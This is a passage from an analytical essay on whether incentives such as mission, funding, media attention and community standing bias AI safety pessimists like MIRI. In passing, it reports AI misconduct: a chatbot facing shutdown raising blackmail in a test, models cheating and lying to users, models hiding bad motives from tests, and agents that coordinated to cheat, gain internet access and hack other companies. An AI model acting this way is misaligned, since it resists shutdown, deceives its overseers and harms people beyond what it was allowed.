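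This mission incentive is stronger when more of the case for a halt depends on alignment failing. Much of the case in MIRI's 2024 strategy depends on that.

### The argument behind MIRI's strategy

MIRI's announcement contains an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Companies may soon build AI that is smarter than people. If they do so before anyone knows how to align it, the result will very likely be human extinction.
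2. Alignment research is very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent this.
3. Survival therefore probably depends on governments halting the development of such AI.
4. Governments and the public are more willing to consider a halt than MIRI expected.
5. A campaign for a halt will probably fail, but everything else is even less likely to work, so policy and public communication should come first.

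Good news about alignment would weaken step 2, on which steps 3 and 5 depend. But step 5 is a comparison, so the news would have to be very good to overturn it. Suppose MIRI's leaders thought that alignment research had a 1% chance of succeeding in time and a campaign had a 4% chance. A breakthrough that raised the chance for research to 2% would delight alignment researchers, but MIRI could fully accept it without changing its plans.

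In the comments on the announcement, someone speaking for MIRI was comfortable relying on step 2, the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but said that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention." If AI were easy to direct at concrete tasks, the commenter added, the priority would be to use AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with it. So for at least one person at MIRI, enough progress on alignment would remove the main reason for a treaty.

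Yudkowsky and Soares hold a stronger version of step 2. They think people shouldn't try to align such AI until they have found ways to make humans smarter. A promising result from today's researchers would have less effect on someone who believes this. Other MIRI staff have more hope for ordinary research.

Another commenter thought step 2 was too confident, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had tried original lines of attack on alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Progress can look impossible until somebody drops a wrong assumption. Physicists, for example, spent decades searching for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed they could do without it. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of step 2, but we can't use it to predict when the breakthrough will come.

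### Why might campaigners miss good news?

A commenter on another copy of MIRI's announcement wondered whether staff recruited partly for their optimism about solving alignment could switch to outreach. Selection for pessimism about alignment now seems the likelier problem. Someone who thinks alignment is going fairly well has little reason to apply for a job warning that it isn't, and an employee who comes to think so has a reason to leave. The staff could therefore end up agreeing on step 2 even if nobody suppresses disagreement.

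Few people at MIRI now have the job of checking that step. At the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and a governance team, but supported only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. It hoped to hire one person to track AI developments and the public conversation about them, and another to measure which arguments work. MIRI has since launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. The people who do this work will come across good alignment results, but their employer's campaign gives them a reason to judge those results strictly.

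A change of mind would also be embarrassing. One person in the 2024 discussion worried that if MIRI kept telling the public that alignment is hard and progress then appeared, it might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress was fake, because most people can't tell fake alignment progress from real progress. That difficulty also gives a campaigner a respectable reason to dismiss almost any good result. MIRI's representative agreed with a reply that MIRI should say what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less on other topics if it turns out to be wrong. This principle seems right, but it also means that MIRI's staff know they would lose trust by reversing their position.

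Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organization created for some purpose comes to focus on its own survival instead. A well-known case is the movement that Francis Townsend, a California doctor, started in the 1930s to demand a federal pension of $200 a month for older Americans. The Social Security Act of 1935 and the economic recovery took away much of its appeal. Sheldon Messinger, a sociologist who studied the movement in the 1950s, found that its leaders had turned to keeping the organization going, partly by selling vitamins. Its local clubs, he found, had become mainly social.

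Townsend's followers could accept that Social Security existed and still complain that its payments were too small. At first, the payments really were small. Under the same pressure, halt campaigners would probably concede that alignment had made some progress but insist that it was nowhere near enough. Someone with no stake in the campaign might say the same thing, so this kind of bias is hard to detect.

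### What do halt campaigns assume?

MIRI sometimes states its position as strongly as its critics suppose. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI said that "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) state MIRI's view more conditionally. They expect extinction if researchers use anything like the field's current understanding or methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything. Someone can believe this and still welcome better methods.

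The case for the draft treaty from MIRI's governance team requires an even weaker claim about alignment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they believe AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. But they say they needn't fully defend that belief, because it is enough that success is "far from guaranteed." They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. They also invite support from people who aren't worried about misalignment, because a halt would reduce mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the danger of war.

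The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, asks for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A researcher who thought alignment was going well could sign it if other experts weren't yet convinced. PauseAI similarly wants a pause on the most powerful models until developers know how to make them safe. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of ControlAI's campaign for a prohibition, cites top experts' warnings that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war. An expert can consider the danger that serious without believing alignment is hopeless.

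MIRI's latest advertising depends even less on pessimism about alignment. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) describes a campaign MIRI launched that November, with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. MIRI's chief executive said that companies are racing to build superintelligence and that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it." This is an argument about consent, and it would still have force if the risk were small. rcc complained that the video never explains why superintelligence would threaten anyone. The advertisement may be unpersuasive, but it doesn't commit MIRI to any particular claim about how alignment research is going.

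Some people would support a pause even if researchers solved alignment completely. One critic of MIRI's 2024 strategy estimated about a 50% chance of doom from alignment failure, and about a 50% chance of doom even if alignment succeeds. "Doom" here includes losing most of the future's potential value. These estimates imply a total risk of about 75%, which a perfect solution to alignment would only reduce to about 50%.

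The person speaking for MIRI resisted adding arguments of this kind, worrying that warning governments about people misusing AI might encourage them to race to get the technology first. Less than two years later, Scher and colleagues listed misuse among the reasons for a halt. Critics might say the campaign is collecting reasons so that it can survive good news about alignment. It may equally be ordinary coalition-building, and different people wrote the two texts. Either way, a group with many reasons for a halt has less need to deny alignment progress, but it is also harder to say what would persuade it to stop campaigning.

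### When does a 10% risk justify a halt?

A simple calculation can test whether a halt makes sense even if alignment will probably succeed. Suppose a future with aligned superintelligence is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and companies have a 10% chance of failing at alignment if they go ahead now. The expected value of going ahead is then 0.9 × 100, or 90.

Now suppose that a halt of several decades gives researchers time to reduce the chance of failure to 2%. Meanwhile, people go without the cures and wealth that AI might have brought. If that lowers the value of success from 100 to 95, a halt is worth 0.98 × 95, or about 93, compared with 90 without one. The halt is therefore the better choice even for supporters who think alignment has a 90% chance of succeeding without it.

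The result depends heavily on the other assumptions. If waiting reduces the halt's value by more than about 8 points instead of 5, going ahead is better. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might well think the reduction is that large, since many of them would die during the halt. Scher and colleagues also admit that their treaty could help authoritarian governments and that a country might build superintelligence in secret. If there is a 5% chance that the halt ends in something as bad as extinction, its value falls to about 88, and going ahead is again better.

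Suppose instead the chance of failure is 50%, and a halt reduces it by the same proportion, to 10%. Going ahead is then worth 50, while a halt is worth about 81, even with the 5% chance of disaster. Campaigners who convince people that alignment is going badly therefore don't have to win the arguments about dictatorship, secret projects and the harm from delay. Pessimism about alignment makes a halt much easier to defend, though a halt doesn't logically require it. The incentive to be pessimistic is therefore real, but weaker than critics claim.

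The calculation also shows that a temporary halt makes sense only if research can reduce the risk. If several more decades of research left the risk at 10%, a halt would be worth only 85.5 even if nothing went wrong, and there would be no point in waiting. Someone who thought alignment was impossible would have to argue for a permanent ban, or for another route to safe superintelligence, such as making people smarter first. MIRI has said it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. Its mission therefore gives it a reason to say that alignment progress is too slow, but much less reason to say that alignment can never work.

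### Would any evidence change their minds?

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory could survive any evidence. They ask for testable predictions about today's models, not an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, and they call a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable." They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't anticipate language models, or that models with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theories had always been compatible with both.

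Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers kept training it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since the coworker might be generous or might be plotting to poison the office. That comparison is only partly fair, because nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies and we have long experience with the motives of people who bring them.

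A better version of this objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares cite models' blackmail, cheating and flattery as evidence for their theory, so they must also give some weight to good behavior. Suppose a model with good motives behaves well in 99% of tests, and a model that has learned to hide bad motives behaves well in 95%. One good result then favors good motives by only 1.04 to 1, while one bad result favors bad motives by 5 to 1. It is therefore reasonable to give a bad result much more weight, but a hundred independent good results would together favor good motives by about 60 to 1.

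In practice the results are far from independent, because a model that hides its motives in one test will probably hide them in the next. This is a good reason to want tests that a deceptive model couldn't easily pass, but it doesn't justify counting only the failures.

Barnett and colleagues' theory that AI has human drives is also hard to refute, because humans have done almost everything. They argue that the bad behavior on Yudkowsky and Soares's list is "distinctly human, not alien," since Hitler, for example, was a real person. They also wrote in November 2025 that the pessimists' theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, but that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. That is still a fair point about plots to kill everyone, but in the summer of 2026 swarms of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and get internet access, and some hacked other companies.

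The deeper disagreement is over whether success with weaker models carries over to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas then have to work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they argue that AI will probably pass through similar stages in which people can notice and fix problems. They credit this process with making language models much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

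Neither side can fully test its prediction until superintelligence exists, which is a good reason to distrust extreme confidence in either one. The dispute about intermediate stages is easier to settle, since researchers can check whether methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. A pessimist who said in advance which of those results would count as good news would have a strong answer to Barnett and colleagues.

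### What would make campaigners change course?

Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting their halt. They want an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, and an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the technology. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

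These are real conditions, but they are hard to apply. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit DeepSeek's R1 model exceeded. During the halt, most of the evidence would therefore have to come from models no larger than today's. If such models reveal little about superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, researchers could build an excellent record for decades without meeting the conditions. MIRI admitted in 2024 that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to proceed, which is one reason it mentioned enhancing human intelligence, where success would be easier to recognize.

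Campaigners also have a reason to demand a halt before more evidence arrives. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need only about 10²² in four years, roughly the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. A government that spent those years watching alignment research might find the halt much harder to enforce. This argument makes sense, but it also gives campaigners a reason to treat moderately good news about alignment as a distraction.

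Valentine (2025), a writer in the same community, suggested in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today." Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share if it falls to a set price, but couldn't define precisely what would count as feeling the same. The condition is also mainly about whether the predicted crisis keeps moving further into the future, so a breakthrough in alignment wouldn't trigger it.

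In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote that alignment research had "made little progress so far," pointing out that users could still easily get models to break their rules and that models still cheated on tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts. That same month, Barnett and colleagues took the growing obedience of the same kind of models as good news. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a model can become much more obedient and still have serious faults. Each group emphasized the evidence that suited its argument.

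Pessimists had less good news to explain away in 2026. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of their book with a post of the same name, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They opened their review of the year with the rapid rise of AI agents and the OpenAI incidents. Citing these incidents is not a sign of bias, because people with no campaign to run would also find them alarming. How MIRI would react to a clear success in alignment is still unknown.

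### What MIRI's earlier reversals show

MIRI has abandoned missions before, which is the best evidence that it can do so again. It stopped trying to speed up AI in the early 2000s. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking, and then it moved to mathematical research on alignment. In 2020, it gave up on its main research program.

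The 2020 decision is hard to explain as goal displacement. An organization mainly interested in its own survival could have kept describing the research as promising, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. Instead, MIRI's leaders admitted the failure and scaled back, and by 2022 yearly spending was about 30% below its 2020 peak. MIRI's staff also had no new mission ready, since the organization turned to public campaigning later.

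A cynic could reply that MIRI has always found another reason to exist, and that its biggest reversals all left its leaders more worried about AI. Admitting that your research has failed is painful, but it doesn't require telling the public that the danger is smaller than you said.

One critic in the 2024 discussion had been arguing with MIRI since 2011. The critic recalled that MIRI was overconfident back then that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and thought it was now probably overconfident that alignment was extremely difficult. If the critic is right, MIRI's change of mind is good evidence that its leaders aren't merely protecting a mission, but it doesn't justify their certainty about their present view.

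## Do attention and community standing reward gloomier claims?

Most people who say that alignment is going badly don't run an organization with a mission to protect, but a YouTube host or a regular on a forum might lose viewers or friends by becoming more hopeful. Such a speaker might put a scarier title on the same claim. Journalists and viewers might also pick out the gloomiest speakers from a group whose views haven't changed. Finally, approval might change what a speaker believes, which is the effect critics usually have in mind and by far the hardest to show.

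### Do people click on bad news?

Some of the best evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, which compared about 53,700 headlines and drew nearly 2.8 million clicks. Each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful," raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

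These effects are small. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so an extra negative word in a headline shown to 100,000 people would add about 32 clicks to the usual 1,390. That gain is useful to a site that tests all its headlines, but too small to build a career on.

Frightening words did worse than negative words in general. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear would attract readers, but headlines with more fear words got slightly fewer clicks. Sad words got slightly more, and angry words made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the theory that predictions of doom attract readers, since a warning of extinction is more frightening than sad. People may still share frightening stories more readily than they read them, because sharing is public and shows others something about them. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*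 points out that such sharing would encourage journalists to write more negative stories. The Upworthy experiments did not test claims about alignment, though, and readers may have changed in the ten years since.

### Does fame go to the gloomy or to the confident?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked some 82,000 predictions by 284 experts over two decades. On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing, according to Marquette University Law School, and fame was the only consistent predictor of their accuracy, with famous experts doing worse. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) quotes his explanation, a "symbiotic triangle" of experts who sound authoritative, media that want ratings and an attentive public.

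Pessimists and optimists both forecast badly in this research. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports that "doomsters" gave an average probability of 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. "Boomsters" gave 65% to rosy outcomes, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000, that happened 15% of the time. The media rewarded both groups for claiming to know more than they did, and neglected experts who kept qualifying their claims.

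So attention seems to favor confidence more than gloom, but the connection is weak. In Tetlock's data, the correlation between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight was 0.28, so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Overconfident experts may also seek publicity, rather than publicity making them overconfident. And Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics and markets, where predicting "more of the same" usually works, while for AI capabilities it has worked poorly in recent years.

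Even a producer who tries to be fair can mislead an audience by booking confident guests. Suppose ten researchers put the chance that alignment fails at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 95%. Their average is 32% and their median is 25%. A debate between the two most extreme would leave out everyone near the median and give viewers an average of 50%, even though no researcher had exaggerated or changed their mind.

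### From "blackmail" to "murder"

YouTube commentator Drew Spartz told an audience in Berkeley about retitling a video that had flopped, The Inquirer reported in April 2026. The video covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," citing a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views.

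Spartz believed the harsher word had worked and recommended the lesson to other creators. But this wasn't an experiment like Upworthy's, so we can't tell how many people would eventually have watched under the old title. The new title didn't change Anthropic's results or, as far as anyone has reported, what Spartz thought of them. It mainly harmed people who saw it and never watched, since they would have learned that an AI was somehow involved in murder but nothing about the artificial situation in which it happened.

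Spartz has since moved from industry news toward stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion." This changes the content of the videos as well as their presentation. An invented takeover mostly shows what its writer can imagine, so it offers less evidence than a video about an experiment, even one with a lurid title.

ControlAI's experience suggests that gloomy claims don't attract much of an audience by themselves. The videos on the group's own channel together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. A paid collaboration with another YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science program SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. In both cases, the group paid to reach an audience that others had built with videos on different subjects.

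Hank Green did not have to agree with the sponsor to make the SciShow episode. He said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us," though he called himself a very optimistic person. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel, without sponsorship. Viewers could mistake the episode for Green's personal warning, so creators have good reason to disclose who paid.

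### What do the sponsors of creators want?

Abramovitch says in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that most AI safety channels lose money and rely on donations. Spartz's is one of the few that earn an income from their videos. The rest need the approval of funders, rather than viewers, to cover their costs.

Abramovitch, who helps direct grants through the funding platform Manifund, proposed a formula for deciding which channels deserve support. It multiplies the minutes people spend watching by scores for the quality of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches the funder's values. The last score runs from −1 to 1. A $1,000 video with 100,000 minutes of viewing and scores of 1 for audience and clarity would earn 50 points per dollar if the funder scored its message 0.5, but −50 if the funder scored it −0.5. In the second case,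 each additional viewer would lower the result further.

This rewards agreement with the funder rather than gloom itself. In Abramovitch's own example, a funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety gives "pause AI" only half marks. But few funders of AI safety videos want to tell the public that alignment is on track, so a popular and accurate video with that message might score badly with nearly all of them. The formula isn't yet precise enough to influence anyone strongly. One creator replied that, with the right data, his score should have been 389 instead of 18.

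The Future of Life Institute's media fund, whose application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, is more open about what it wants. Its page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, tells applicants that companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence "despite having no way to control it." In September 2026 it gave priority to content about harms and incidents, loss of control, and the industry's "race-to-replace" people. Creators could still get money for explaining safety research, including research that went well, and the institute requires them to disclose its support. But the page tells applicants what the institute has already concluded.

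The Frame Fellowship, a residential program for creators in San Francisco, has a looser rule. During its first eight-week session in early 2026, 60% of each fellow's output had to be about AI's effects on society. Videos on job losses counted as much as videos on extinction, so the rule set the subject without requiring a particular conclusion.

The funding and work that fellows got afterwards probably matter more. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, one of Frame's founders reports that 60% of the 11 fellows went on to get funding or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. One fellow's average audience rose from 20,000 to 200,000 views per video. Seismic hired him, and the Future of Life Institute agreed to fund him for a year. The other fellows very likely noticed what was rewarded, even if nobody told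 them what to say.

Frame would be a good place to test whether such rewards change beliefs, because most of the first fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. A researcher could have asked them and the roughly 140 rejected applicants how alignment was going, once before the fellowship and again a year later. No one seems to have done so. The second group of 14 may be harder to study this way, since *Meet the Fellows* lists past engagement with AI safety among the organizers' selection criteria. Several of those fellows also came to work with safety organizations, which gave them a reason to please their hosts.

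### Does grant money slant the news?

In the fall of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter. Tani (2025) explains in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career journalists to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and The Verge. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure.

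Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, answered that the center keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at several of the newsrooms confirmed that their own editors supervise the fellows. Coefficient Giving, another funder, said it plays no part in coverage decisions.

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* focuses on Tarbell's separate grants for individual articles, which it says average more than $7,600 and run as high as $20,000. A panel judges the proposals, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The Dossier argues that whoever chooses which stories get paid for has no need to edit them. None of the sharpest critics claims that anyone gives the reporters orders. The article is a polemic and says a good deal about Moskovitz's donations to Democrats, but its argument about story selection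 is sound, because a freelancer who needs the money will pitch what the panel seems to like.

It is unclear whether Tarbell's panel favors pessimistic proposals. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports Tarbell's statement that its donors have no editorial control, and Tarbell's website says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." Tani, who thinks editors should hesitate before accepting Tarbell-funded reporters, found that some of their stories were positive about AI and that others criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic. The story that started the dispute was about a company's legal tactics, not about whether alignment is failing. To show a slant, a critic would need to compare the proposals Tarbell funded with those it rejected.

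Journalists can also get money from AI companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* reports that OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show that interviews technology executives, and put it under the company's head of communications while promising it editorial independence. In July 2026, OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news. Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI was helping to pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. *The Washington Post*, whose report on sponsored creators ran in The Inquirer, also has a content partnership with OpenAI. Tarbell's grants could still do harm, but a news organization short of money doesn't have to seek it from pessimists.

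### Does the public reward talk of extinction?

Marketers who want people to worry about AI tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the famous open letters of 2023, whereas stories about chatbots and suicide in August 2025 brought a burst of interest.

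Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They add that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being moved by warnings of extinction. These explanations are more speculative than the test results. But the lead author works for Seismic, whose most serious concern is extinction, so the finding that extinction warnings make poor advertising wasn't especially welcome.

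An earlier Seismic Foundation survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), similarly found that 60% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. A commentator who wanted only to please the public would do better to discuss chatbots and teenagers than alignment. Seeking attention may therefore draw campaigners away from pessimistic claims about alignment as much as it encourages stronger ones.

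This is compatible with a video about murder getting 10 million views. People may click on things that don't persuade them, and a video can be a hit with only a small part of YouTube's audience, while a campaign needs people to act. The public mood has also shifted since 2025, when Seismic found AI low on people's lists of important problems. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. The poll covers every kind of worry about AI, so it doesn't show how much interest in alignment has grown.

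### Can praise change what a person believes?

In The Batch, Andrew Ng explains how people become alarmists by pointing to both praise and the wish to stay consistent. Praise can move people toward the view that earns it, but the wish to stay consistent holds them to whatever they said before, including that alignment is going well. So consistency could explain why a pessimist stays pessimistic, but not why a hopeful person becomes pessimistic.

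Paul Christiano is a useful case because he was long known as one of the more hopeful alignment researchers. He expected AI to improve fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger.

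Ng's account fits this case poorly. Christiano already had a high reputation as a moderate, and staying consistent would have meant remaining one. His new warning did win him headlines, and other prominent researchers were backing an Anthropic researcher's warning at the time, which may have made it easier for him to speak. But his statement also came soon after OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies, and this new evidence gave him a reason to worry apart from any attention he might gain.

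Better evidence for Ng's claim would be someone whose warnings grew after each burst of attention while little new was happening in alignment. Such people may well exist among the many who now make a living from AI commentary, but so far critics have described them in general terms without documenting a case.

### How much do friends matter?

Matthew Barnett thinks peers sway people more than money does. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he gave the example of billionaires who campaign for higher taxes. One person's campaigning almost never decides a tax law. Suppose a billionaire would lose $10 million a year under a new tax and has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the vote. Supporting the tax then costs an expected $10 a year, and the approval of friends easily makes up for that.

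Barnett's argument seems right about someone who posts about alignment in the evenings and earns nothing from it. It is less convincing about the head of a nonprofit, whose donors may react directly to what that person says. Barnett offered the argument partly in defense of Yudkowsky, but changing his mind would affect Yudkowsky's salary far more than a speech affects a billionaire's taxes.

Money and friendship are also hard to separate in this community. The Frame founder who described the program read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, turned down a consulting job and moved to the San Francisco area to work on AI safety. The first Frame fellows shared a house, which the founder says brought them closer. A fellow who later decided that alignment was going fine might have to tell their housemates, collaborators and likely employers, who could be the same few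 people.

Yarrow Bouchard, who had raised the question of MIRI's salaries, thought ideology was a stronger influence than pay and mentioned "the allure of millennialism." Millennialist movements expect an upheaval that will soon end the present world, often with a better one to follow. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. When the day passed, many gave up, but others decided they had misunderstood what was supposed to happen.

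Pessimists about alignment do resemble Miller's followers in some ways. They belong to a small group that thinks it has seen what others have missed, and the danger makes most other concerns look trivial, which can give a person's life a great deal of meaning. If identity is the main reason for their pessimism, we should expect them to keep postponing the disaster without becoming less sure of it. But people who expect AI to end disease and poverty within a few years fit the description at least as well, and they also get to look forward to a better world. We also can't use the comparison to judge whether a particular warning is true, because Miller, unlike alignment researchers, had no experiments for skeptics to repeat.

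Opinion differs between the safety community and the wider field. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyzed 3,718 answers from AI researchers to an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, though a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI. Researchers who named another worry may still think existential risk is serious, so the 3% figure doesn't show how many expect alignment to succeed. Peer pressure could produce the difference between the two groups, but so could worried people choosing to work on safety, or safety researchers knowing more about the problem.

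Members of the community visibly disagree about the risk, which they presumably wouldn't do if it punished hope severely. Christiano kept his standing through years of comparative optimism. In one survey of people who work on existential risk, a respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Bouchard, who thought everyone in the movement should read Barnett's attack on Yudkowsky and Soares, recommended it to a member who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

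The essay's reception was less encouraging. Bouchard complained that only one comment addressed its substance, while a great many discussed whether money had biased someone. This is a small sample from one website, but a community could politely tolerate optimists without answering their arguments, and so learn very little from them.

### Where does gloom cost standing?

Outside this circle, pessimism can be a handicap. In April 2026 The Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and companies saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A young academic who says alignment is hopeless may therefore look unserious to those who decide on hiring and promotion. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said policymakers in Washington now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. After someone threw a Molotov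 cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers." That criticism probably made the label less attractive to people looking for jobs in the industry.

Researchers who work with AI companies have a more specific reason to be careful, because they may need the companies' models, data and goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, sees "a real risk" that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" and worries that they are reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt the companies too much. His concern is more about the solutions researchers propose than about how serious they say the problem is. A researcher could keep saying that alignment is in trouble, which may even help to justify the next joint project, without saying that the company should stop.

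## What have pessimists given up, and what does that prove?

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, even though he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. Defenders of pessimists often cite him, along with people who have resigned, gone on hunger strike or lost their jobs.

Giving something up can be good evidence of sincerity, as Spence's model suggests. The evidence is stronger if the loss was large for that person, they knew about it beforehand, and fame, funding or a new organization did not make up for it. It also matters which belief the act supports. People leave AI companies because they think alignment is failing, because they think one company is careless, or because AI seems dangerous in general. Someone who leaves a company because it is careless may be quite hopeful about alignment.

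### Kokotajlo's equity

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticizing the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who saw the document, wrote that people who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison).

Time puts Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. He estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000 at most. He refused because he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI later. He didn't yet know what he would say and was a little scared of media attention, so he doesn't seem to have been planning a career as a commentator.

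After Piper's reporting, OpenAI said it wouldn't take vested equity from people who hadn't signed, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares. This hardly weakens the evidence, because he expected to lose them when he refused to sign. Even if he had thought OpenAI was only 50% likely to take them, his expected loss would have been $1 million.

Kokotajlo later became well known for his refusal and founded a nonprofit that published the *AI 2027* scenario. He might have foreseen some of these rewards, but $2 million would have been a very high price for them.

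His refusal is some of the best evidence that a prominent pessimist means what he says. But he said he quit because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and their ability to handle advanced AI responsibly, and he signed a letter arguing that all the leading companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Someone could agree with all of this and still think alignment research was going well, if they expected the companies to ignore its results.

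### Do resignations cost much?

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as earlier insiders who issued warnings, but their departures were very different.

Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He was 75 and already rich, and he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he probably gave up little by leaving. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly, so his resignation supports the view that AI is dangerous in general. I am more impressed by his statement that part of him regretted his life's work, since few eminent scientists want to say that of the research that made them famous.

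Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that it had put products ahead of safety, and soon joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Someone who thought alignment was hopeless would be unlikely to take that job. Sutskever left the same week and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. He then started his own company, which investors valued at billions of dollars within months.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose publicity Goertzel attacked, gave up something more definite, his unvested shares in Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he quit the company in September 2026 after four months, two months before the shares would have started to vest. Vesting would have begun in November, the month Anthropic went public. The company was already preparing for the listing when he left, so he could have waited if he had mainly wanted money.

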